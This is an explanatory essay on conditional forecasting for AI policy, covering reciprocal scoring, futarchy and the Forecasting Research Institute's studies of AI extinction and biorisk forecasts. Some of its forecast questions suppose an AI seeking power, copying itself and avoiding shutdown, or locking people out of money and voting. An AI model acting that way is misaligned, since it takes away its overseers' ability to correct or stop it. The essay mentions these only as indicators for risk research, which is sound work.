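# Conditional forecasting for AI policy

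## What a conditional forecast is, and the 2022 proposal to judge policies by it

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome, assuming that something else happens. An example is "If Congress passes a licensing law for large AI models, there is a 3% chance of a major AI accident by 2035." It is written P(X|A), the probability of outcome X given condition A. An unconditional forecast, P(X), is the probability of the outcome without assuming any condition, so it takes into account everything that could affect the outcome, including the chance that the law passes. The ways the condition can turn out (the law passes or it does not) are called its branches.

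Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to put accurate probabilities on future events, have mostly covered short-run trends. P(X) alone is little help to an official deciding whether to back the licensing law. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a new kind of tournament that would estimate how much each candidate policy reduces a catastrophic risk. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania known for his work on "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Swift Centre have all collected conditional forecasts about AI.

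### The arithmetic

The 2022 paper contains an invented AI example that is handy for the basic sums. There is a 50% chance that by 2030 AI systems score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems. If they do, there is a 45% chance that annual global economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045. If they do not, the chance is 10%. The law of total probability gives the unconditional forecast as an average of the branches, each weighted by its own probability:

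P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A) = 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 27.5%

Forecasts are coherent when they agree with the laws of probability. Someone who accepts the three inputs but puts the unconditional chance of such growth at 15% is incoherent and must change at least one of the four numbers. Lowering the chance of a high APPS score to about 14% would make them coherent. No change to that chance could make an unconditional forecast of 50% coherent, because a weighted average of 45% and 10% cannot exceed 45%. Forecasters can check coherence before the outcome is known, which is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock value these checks for rare and distant events, but a coherent forecast can still be wrong.

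For that, forecasters need a score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A 45% forecast of a high APPS score earns (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30 if the score comes and 0.45² = 0.20 if it does not. The rule is proper, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 45% and reports it expects a score of 0.2475; one who believes 45% and reports 60% expects 0.27. (The 2022 paper doubles the formula, which leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged.)

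The 2022 proposal favors a logarithmic scoring rule for very small risks. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who gave it a 1% and a 0.1% chance get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who said zero gets a score of negative infinity, which later forecasts can't offset.

### Learning from an event and choosing a policy

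People use conditional forecasts for two purposes. One is to work out what to believe about a later outcome if an indicator, an early event that bears on that outcome, occurs. The APPS example is of this sort. It requires only that growth be more likely in a world with high test scores, not that the scores cause the growth. The other purpose is to judge what a policy would change. Both are written P(X|A), so people can mistake one for the other.

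Suppose the world is either dangerous or calm, with equal probability, and nobody yet knows which. Legislators respond to danger, so an AI safety law is much likelier to pass in the dangerous world. The law halves the risk of serious harm in either world.

| | Dangerous world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in this world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
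| Risk of harm without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of harm with the law | 10% | 1% |

Suppose a forecaster knows the whole table. If the law passes, the world is dangerous with probability 80%, so the risk of harm is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If the law fails, the world is dangerous with probability only 20%, so the risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. Both conditional forecasts are correct. They are also coherent, averaging to an unconditional risk of 6.9%. But someone who read them as advice would conclude that the law raises the risk by nearly half, when it actually halves the risk.

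Suppose someone decides the law's fate regardless of the state of the world. If they impose it, the risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, and if they block it, the risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. A legislator deciding how to vote needs these two figures, while an insurer who wants to know the risk once the law has passed should use the conditional forecast of 8.2%. The conditional forecasts differ from the legislator's figures because of confounding, meaning that the state of the world affects both whether the law passes and how much harm follows.

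*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had made the same point about mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mandates could lower deaths, but governments could also impose them because deaths were rising. Even a forecaster sure that masks save lives might therefore be right to predict more deaths given a mandate than without one.

### Immediate implementation

The 2022 paper's remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else held constant, and to compare the result with a baseline in which nobody intervenes. Forecasters then don't have to consider what sort of world would have adopted the policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of a steep carbon tax, which could be effective but look useless in an ordinary conditional forecast because legislatures pass it only once Florida is under water. A delayed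 start would also make the forecast harder. If people in March 2020 had forecast the effect of a mask mandate starting in March 2021, they would have had to imagine every course the pandemic might take in between and average over them.

The paper's measure of a policy's worth is absolute risk mitigation (ARM), which is the probability of the harm without the policy minus its probability with the policy. (The printed equation appears to subtract in the opposite order, which would give a helpful policy a negative score.) In the worked example, ARM is 11% − 5.5% = 5.5 percentage points, whereas the naive conditional forecasts would have given −2.6 points.

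The choice of baseline changes the answer. One version of the method in the 2021 paper uses the unconditional probability as the baseline, which already includes some chance that the policy is adopted by the normal route. For the AI law, this gives a difference of 6.9% − 5.5% = 1.4 percentage points. The larger figure compares passing the law now with never passing it, while the smaller one compares passing it now with letting the legislature act when it sees fit. The legislature in the example usually acts when the danger is real, so much of the law's benefit is already in the baseline. A footnote in the 2021 paper suggests collecting all three numbers, which seems safer.

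ARM is an absolute quantity because halving a 1-in-1,000 risk does a hundred times as much good as halving a 1-in-100,000 risk. To compare policies with different costs, the 2022 paper divides ARM by cost. That ratio can mislead on its own. If three policies cut a risk by 1 point for $1 million, 2 points for $100 million and 5 points for $1 billion, the cheapest has by far the highest ratio, but a government with $100 million to spend on a single policy should choose the second. Where the risk depends on earlier events, the paper proposes that forecasters estimate ARM along the branches of a conditional tree, a diagram that splits a distant outcome by what happens first.

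The authors acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. No government will enact the policy overnight with all else equal, so the forecasts are counterfactual and later events can't resolve them. The question also leaves out whether the policy could pass and whether officials who never wanted it would enforce it. The authors see this as an advantage because forecasters can no longer blame a bad prediction on botched implementation, but botched implementation may be most of what a policymaker has to worry about.

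### Reciprocal scoring

A forecast cannot receive a Brier score unless its question resolves, and little stops forecasters from guessing or campaigning if they are not scored. Reciprocal scoring is a substitute in which organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into separate teams, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Predictions with a smaller squared distance from that median earn larger prizes. Scores are ready within days, even for questions about 2100.

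This should bring out honest forecasts because each forecaster has to guess what careful, accurate people will conclude, and usually the best way to find out is to do the careful work yourself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues test the idea on three imaginary forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all reach 500 million by serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by deviating alone. But only the high-effort outcome remains an equilibrium if one of the three always does the work, the others know it, the prize justifies the effort, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer.

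A more general model in the paper gives each forecaster the payoff

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f is the forecast, θ the truth, f̄ the average of the other forecasts, α the weight the person puts on being right, π the size of the prize and C(e) the cost of effort. The best f is a weighted average of the forecaster's estimate of θ and their estimate of f̄. If all a forecaster has is one unbiased reading of the truth, that reading is the best guess at both, so they report it. A bigger prize makes it worth paying for a more precise reading.

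The result depends on its assumptions. If forecasters share background knowledge, the others' answers will tilt towards the shared view, and so will the answer of anyone trying to match them. Someone who has read an obscure but important article may match the others better by ignoring it. The paper suggests using large teams to counter this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Large teams help less with an unusual judgement than with a fact that others can look up.

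Collusion is a more ordinary threat. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their numbers and skip the research. The paper's countermeasures are anonymity, monitoring and extra teams. These don't help if both teams misunderstand the problem in the same way, because their forecasts will still match and they will collect their prizes. The 2022 paper concedes that this can happen, and that the danger is worse for forecasts of policy effects than for ordinary forecasts, which are eventually checked against what happens.

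It is also doubtful that serious work leads everyone to one answer about AI. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that a related device, the self-resolving prediction market, cannot be truthful unless participants start with the same beliefs (a common prior). In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters argue for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists began more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. A forecaster would therefore have reason to give a different number when scored against a panel of superforecasters than when scored against a panel of specialists, whatever they personally believed.

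### Two tests

In the first of the 2021 paper's two studies, 1,284 online participants (after exclusions) forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on accuracy, which the paper calls Brier scoring. Another competed on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, which is reciprocal scoring. A control group received prizes by lottery. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for Brier scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. The two scoring groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did better than the control group. Seventeen superforecasters, also competing for accuracy prizes, scored −0.87.

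On a secondary measure that used the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). I would not put much weight on the gap, because that measure adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome and so favours narrow ranges even when they aren't justified.

A more important limit of the design is that the reciprocal group was predicting the forecasts of people whose prizes depended on what really happened. In a contest over policy effects, neither team's prizes would depend on that. The study shows that predicting good forecasters can motivate as much care as predicting events, but it doesn't show that two such teams will converge on the truth.

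The second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020 Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to predict total US deaths from COVID-19, first as a baseline and then under each of eleven single policies and two bundles, each taking effect at once across the country. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both the ranking and the estimated effects were plausible. A bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with a median estimate of 48,000 deaths avoided. The estimates for its three parts added up to more, 64,750, as expected if masks matter less when people stay at home. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last, with no estimated effect on deaths in 2020.

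Later research partly supported the forecasters' rankings. A study of 114 European areas also found that limits on large gatherings were among the weaker measures. The forecasters ranked stay-at-home orders as the best single policy, but several later analyses found weak evidence for them. However, the tournament's version was stricter than most American orders.

Unlike the forecasts of policy effects, the baseline forecasts could be checked against actual deaths, and they were poor. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the count was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but deaths had passed 300,000 by the end of September. Skilled forecasters with every incentive to agree had badly underestimated the epidemic. The error may not have changed their ranking of policies, but estimates of lives saved depend on how many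 lives are at risk.

Of 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, with an average difference of 15%. Seven respondents agreed that they had treated their own team's median as a good proxy for the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four said they had allowed for bias on the other team, and three said they had thought they knew something the others did not. The theory was meant to rule out these departures from honest reporting, though on this evidence they were small.

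### The dispute over conditional markets

Reciprocal scoring gives up checking forecasts against actual outcomes in order to estimate the causal effects of policies. An alternative that keeps this check is a conditional prediction market, in which traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an outcome occurs, and the operator refunds every bet if the condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that organisations should run one such market for each option and choose the option with the best price, a scheme he calls futarchy.

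In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that this cannot work as its proponents claim, because the prices estimate P(A|B), the chance of A when one observes B. A decision needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A when one brings B about. The AI law above illustrates the difference. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), made the same point with an imaginary presidential election in which the risk of a nuclear attack is 2/7 whichever candidate one installs, but differs depending on which candidate voters elect.

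Letting the market make the decision itself would remove outside confounders, but prices could still favor the worse option. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result every time, and traders think that result is 59% likely to be heads. The operator will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because if others discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund, while if they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win.

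Changing the payouts does not help, because a refunded bet gives no information about what would have happened if it had stood. Two traders who disagree only about those cases will therefore bid the same. Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up a version of the coin market, and traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The article defends futarchy by arguing that the set-up is contrived, since real decisions seldom come with exactly known odds and a scheduled revelation.

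Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in the coin markets are badly biased and that it would be a mistake to act on them naively. He argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. A decision made at once, on the information already in the price, reveals nothing new. Hanson would therefore let insiders trade, announce the moment of decision just beforehand, and, where the moment is uncertain, hold a new market at each possible date with "wait" as one of the options. This is a strong answer to the coin examples, but it depends on how institutions behave and does not make conditional prices causal in general. Dynomight wants people to read such markets as sceptically as any other observational statistic, not to abolish them.

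The other solution is randomisation. Hanson's essay *Decision Selection Bias* suggests rejecting at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, which should give good estimates of what happens without adoption. In the worked example, the result depends on what forecasters condition on. If a lottery blocks 5% of the laws that would have passed, the risk given no law rises only from 5.6% to 6.1%. This is still below the 8.2% risk given the law, so the law still looks harmful. If forecasters instead condition on the lottery having blocked the law, the risk without it is 16.4%, which shows that the law halves the risk.

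AI legislation meets few of these conditions. Months or years pass between a forecast and a vote, legislators learn things in the meantime, and none has promised to follow a market price or a lottery. A market on "harm by 2035 if the law passes by 2028" necessarily contains the sequence Hanson identified as a problem. Asking forecasters to assume immediate implementation removes the gap between forecast and decision, but the forecast can then no longer be resolved, and resolution is what made betting attractive.

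## Forecasts conditional on early indicators: the conditional trees study of AI risk

An indicator can be informative even if it is confounded, but picking the right one is hard. Many things will happen in AI before 2030, and few of them should change anyone's estimate of the risk in 2100. Conditional trees are a method for finding those few.

### Building a tree

To build a conditional tree, a team starts with the distant outcome and looks for earlier events that would change its probability and that will resolve within a few years. The first event splits the tree into two branches, and the next event splits each of those. Forecasters give a probability at each split, assuming the outcomes above it. Karger and colleagues extend their APPS example into a tree with three layers: test scores by 2030, economic growth by 2045, and an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070. In this example,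 the chance of catastrophe is 20% if scores are high and growth is fast, and 1% if neither happens. Their example of a bad tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, which makes no difference to the forecasts further down.

The 2022 paper proposes judging a question before it resolves by its Evidence Ratio:

Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation within the two branches)

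The means and standard deviations are calculated across a panel of forecasters, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an indicator has a 40% chance of occurring. The panel's mean forecast of the outcome is 19% if the indicator occurs and 4% if it does not, so the unconditional forecast is 0.4 × 19% + 0.6 × 4% = 10%. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points when the indicator occurs and 2 points when it does not, the ratio is 15/4 = 3.75, whereas the Red Sox question would score about zero.

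A high ratio means that the answer moves forecasts a long way and that forecasters agree on the resulting forecasts, though they may agree because they share a mistake. The ratio also doesn't depend on how likely the indicator is, so it would still be 3.75 if the 40% chance were 1%. Karger and colleagues address this in a footnote, advising teams to look for events between two extremes. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change estimates of nuclear extinction risk but is extremely unlikely, while a naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely change them.

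The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a measure that does count the chance of the indicator. Value of information (VOI) is the amount by which a forecaster expects to change their mind on learning the answer:

VOI = P(A) × D(P(X|A), P(X)) + P(not A) × D(P(X|not A), P(X))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new forecast q is from the old forecast p. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay that builds on FRI's work, gives the same calculation as computer code. With base-2 logarithms, D in the example is 0.053 if the indicator occurs and 0.037 if it does not, so VOI is 0.4 × 0.053 + 0.6 × 0.037 = 0.043 bits. That number is hard to interpret, so FRI divides it by the value of learning whether X happens, which is 0.469 bits for a 10% forecast.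 The indicator is therefore worth about 9% of the maximum. If the indicator had a 1% chance of occurring and the conditional forecasts stayed the same, it would be worth 0.9%.

### The 2024 study

FRI tried the method on AI between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then suggested events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change the estimate. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

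Few of these ideas were precise enough to forecast. One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks large numbers of people out of an important administrative system. FRI's question writers turned this into a list of thresholds for 2030, any one of which would count as a warning shot, such as AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

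The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the concerned experts' views well guessed which questions those experts would pick. FRI used both sets of answers to draw up a shortlist, and the same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. On average, these superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%. Eleven concerned experts, who put it at 17% on average, answered three or six questions each, so only four to six of them rated any one question.

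Even these forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first. If someone gives extinction a 10% probability and an indicator a 40% probability, their probability of extinction given the indicator can't exceed 25%, because 0.4 × 25% is already 10%. The survey software flagged such answers and prompted forecasters to revise them.

The table gives the mean VOI of the leading questions as a percentage of the maximum.

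| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts judge the response ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
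| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high in 2070, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

One superforecaster produced most of the 3.55% for the lockout question. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5%. Three of those forecasters would not have changed their forecast at all, and one would have lowered it. One person's strong opinion also determined the rank of the question about a million deaths. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in the average because one person in eight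 may represent a real faction in a larger population. That possibility is a good reason to ask more people, but keeping the answers makes the ranking depend heavily on who happened to take part.

Within each group, no two questions differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences between the groups could reflect expertise, forecasting skill or prior opinion, because every expert who took part in the survey was worried and every superforecaster was sceptical. The interviewees were also not typical of experts. FRI found them through its funder and its own contacts. Of the 21, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, whereas the median AI expert in FRI's 2022 tournament said 3%.

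Still, some of the contrasts make sense. If no AI is both highly capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend) by 2070, the experts' forecasts of extinction rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI at all.

To combine individually rated questions into a tree, seven of the superforecasters also made forecasts for all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions. Their forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Each additional question would double the number of combinations, which limits how large a tree anyone can fill in by hand.

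### Comparison with popular questions

To compare the interview questions with existing ones, FRI had the superforecasters rate ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mainly for their number of users. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were rated more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

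The result for 2030 does not depend on the one extreme answer. Without the lockout question, the other interview questions still average about 0.8% of the maximum, against about 0.1% for the platform questions. The way the questions were selected may explain more of the difference. FRI took most of the interview questions from a pool of 75 because they had looked promising in an earlier round of ratings, partly by the same superforecasters. It chose the platform questions for their popularity, and the platforms had not been trying to write informative indicators. The result is evidence that interviewing and filtering together do better than choosing popular questions, but it doesn't show that a typical interview question is nine times better.

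The filter was also crude. A question about AI buying goods on its own, which FRI had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. FRI had dropped the question about a million deaths but restored it for a later survey, where it ranked first.

The interviews turned up subjects that the platforms neglected. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topic labels in the interview set, but only 7% in a set of 265 platform questions, where nearly half the labels were for AI capabilities and investment. But the process takes a lot of skilled labour, and experts were less keen on rating questions than on suggesting them. McCaslin and colleagues think language models could do some of the work. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small contest in 2023 where participants judged questions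 from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative, on average, than questions written by people.

The study's panel was small, so more forecasters would help. In August 2024, Metaculus opened *Conditional Trees*, a public series that includes the extinction question and four of the best indicators. Users can forecast the probability of extinction if each indicator occurs and if it doesn't.

### Finding what divides two camps

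FRI also used conditional forecasts to study disagreement about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which both sides have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their own minds. Participants argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

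Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible indicators. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the indicator would occur and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and permanent collapse. Pairing a sceptic's answers with a concerned participant's shows how far apart their estimates of catastrophe would still be once both knew whether the indicator had occurred.

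The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 to an expected 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

Arithmetic partly explains why the figure is so small. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give an indicator a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, their forecasts rise to 45% and 4.2%, and if it does not, they fall to 20% and 0.2%. The gap between them becomes 40.8 or 19.8 points, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8 = 24 points, the same as today. Coherent forecasters who agree on an indicator's probability cannot expect it to bring them closer. To expect their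 forecasts to converge, they need an indicator whose probability they dispute, but in FRI's 2022 tournament experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the short run.

Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

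The two groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, and their most informative questions were about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research. Many sceptics regarded alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people would solve when they had to, so they would learn little from a failed research programme. The METR question was useful to both groups, because a positive finding would give sceptics the demonstration they wanted, and years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030.

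Forecasts changed little over eight weeks of argument. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public, not the sceptics' arguments.

A disaster caused by AI is evidence of danger, but it also leads to precautions, and a single conditional forecast combines both effects. If forecasters expect a strong enough response, the disaster can lower their forecast of catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, forecasts of catastrophe fell if AI caused a series of escalating disasters, mostly because participants expected governments to react. In the trees study, whose experts overlapped substantially with the collaboration's concerned group, forecasts of extinction nearly doubled on average if AI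 locked people out of money or voting. When a reader asked about the trees result, the Forecasting Research Institute said the discrepancy might come from the different wording or from the very small number of respondents.

### Checking the forecasts

Neither report tests whether people update as their conditional forecasts imply. Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again from that year. One interview question, about AI writing review articles and commercial apps without human help, had a 2026 deadline, but it never reached the shortlist, so the superforecasters gave it no more than a quick guess. (In FRI's separate work on biological risk, AI has already met one indicator, a virology test.)

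Even in 2030 the comparison will be difficult. Between July 2023 and early 2024, one superforecaster in the trees study raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the four leading indicators were still unresolved. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in those months, or thinking through scenarios, may have caused the increases. By 2030 forecasters will have learned much more than the answer to any one question, so a forecast that differs from the old P(X|A) is not necessarily a mistake. A fair test would need many questions on unrelated subjects, so that the effects of other news could average out.

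A quicker check would be to see whose near-term forecasts are accurate and trust their long-run forecasts more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried this with its 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports scores for the 38 questions that had resolved. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

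This is weak evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant, because the questions were a poor test of skill. Many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as assuming no change. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

On AI alone, the experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'. Across three language-model benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, experts had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But experts had also expected more progress than superforecasters in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and their forecasts on those questions were less accurate. The four AI results are also closely related,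 so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

Faster progress also might not change the superforecasters' minds about extinction. In the trees study, they gave machines a 53% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, but rated that among the least informative events on the list. Forecasters with those views could be wrong about every benchmark and, by their own account, still have little reason to change their extinction estimate for 2100.

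## Forecasts conditional on AI capabilities and policies: biological risk and the economy

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The study covered thirteen possible AI capabilities, and several others raised the forecast by a similar amount. The generalists gave similar answers.

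In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts also forecast the effect of safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. AI companies would have to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), and major economies would have to require DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

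The absolute risk mitigation (ARM) is 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the risk the capability added. This reduction applies only if AI has given half of non-experts this ability. If today's risk is 0.3%, no safeguard could reduce it by 0.85 points. The figure also measures the safeguards' effect only if the experts ignored the reasons a government might have for adopting them.

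### After AI passed the test

Most participants expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. This does not necessarily mean that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%.

That would be right for a coherent forecaster who learned only that AI had passed the test. The question supposed that AI would pass in the first quarter of 2026, so the 1.5% already allows for success several years ahead of expectations. The 0.3% baseline came from people who thought early success unlikely. Anyone who held both forecasts can't have given early success more than a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is 0.3%.

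Passing the test early is also a sign that AI is progressing quickly in general. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI's practical help with biology is advancing fast. The annual risk of an epidemic is 2.2% if it is and 0.09% if it isn't. AI has a 90% chance of passing the test by early 2026 if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. The baseline risk is then 0.1 × 2.2% + 0.9 × 0.09% = 0.3%. If AI passes the test by then, the probability of fast progress rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045) = 67%, and the risk rises to 1.5%. These results match both of the experts' medians, even though passing the test doesn't cause any epidemics in this example.

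Later evidence can also lower the estimated risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of those with access to AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant. Suppose such a result had a 30% chance of occurring if progress was fast and an 80% chance if it was slow. In the example, the probability of fast progress would fall from 67% to 43%, and the risk from 1.5% to about 1%. So 1.5% was a reasonable starting point in April 2025, but it should be updated as new evidence appears. The trial's results are also becoming dated, since newer models may help novices more than those of mid-2025 did.

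*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provides some evidence of how forecasters have reacted. The researchers surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known, and 65 of the 77 again three months later. Respondents estimated the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that causes either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, a broader outcome than in the earlier study. Among those who answered twice, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% when they learned the results. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

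The first of these surveys took place after o3's success, yet its median was far below 1.5%. The survey used a different panel, so it can't show whether the 2025 experts changed their minds, but it suggests that informed people do not treat the virology test as strong evidence of danger.

Evidence of practical skill would change the respondents' forecasts more. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, the median forecast would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks, it would be 1.3%. This is close to the 1.25% that the 2025 experts forecast if half of non-experts could synthesise influenza. But most respondents didn't expect success rates this high soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

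The forecasters' record gives little reason for confidence in either direction. They were too cautious about the virology test, but in the trial they expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, five times the actual rate. Virologists overestimated most, predicting 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

### Three scenarios for the economy

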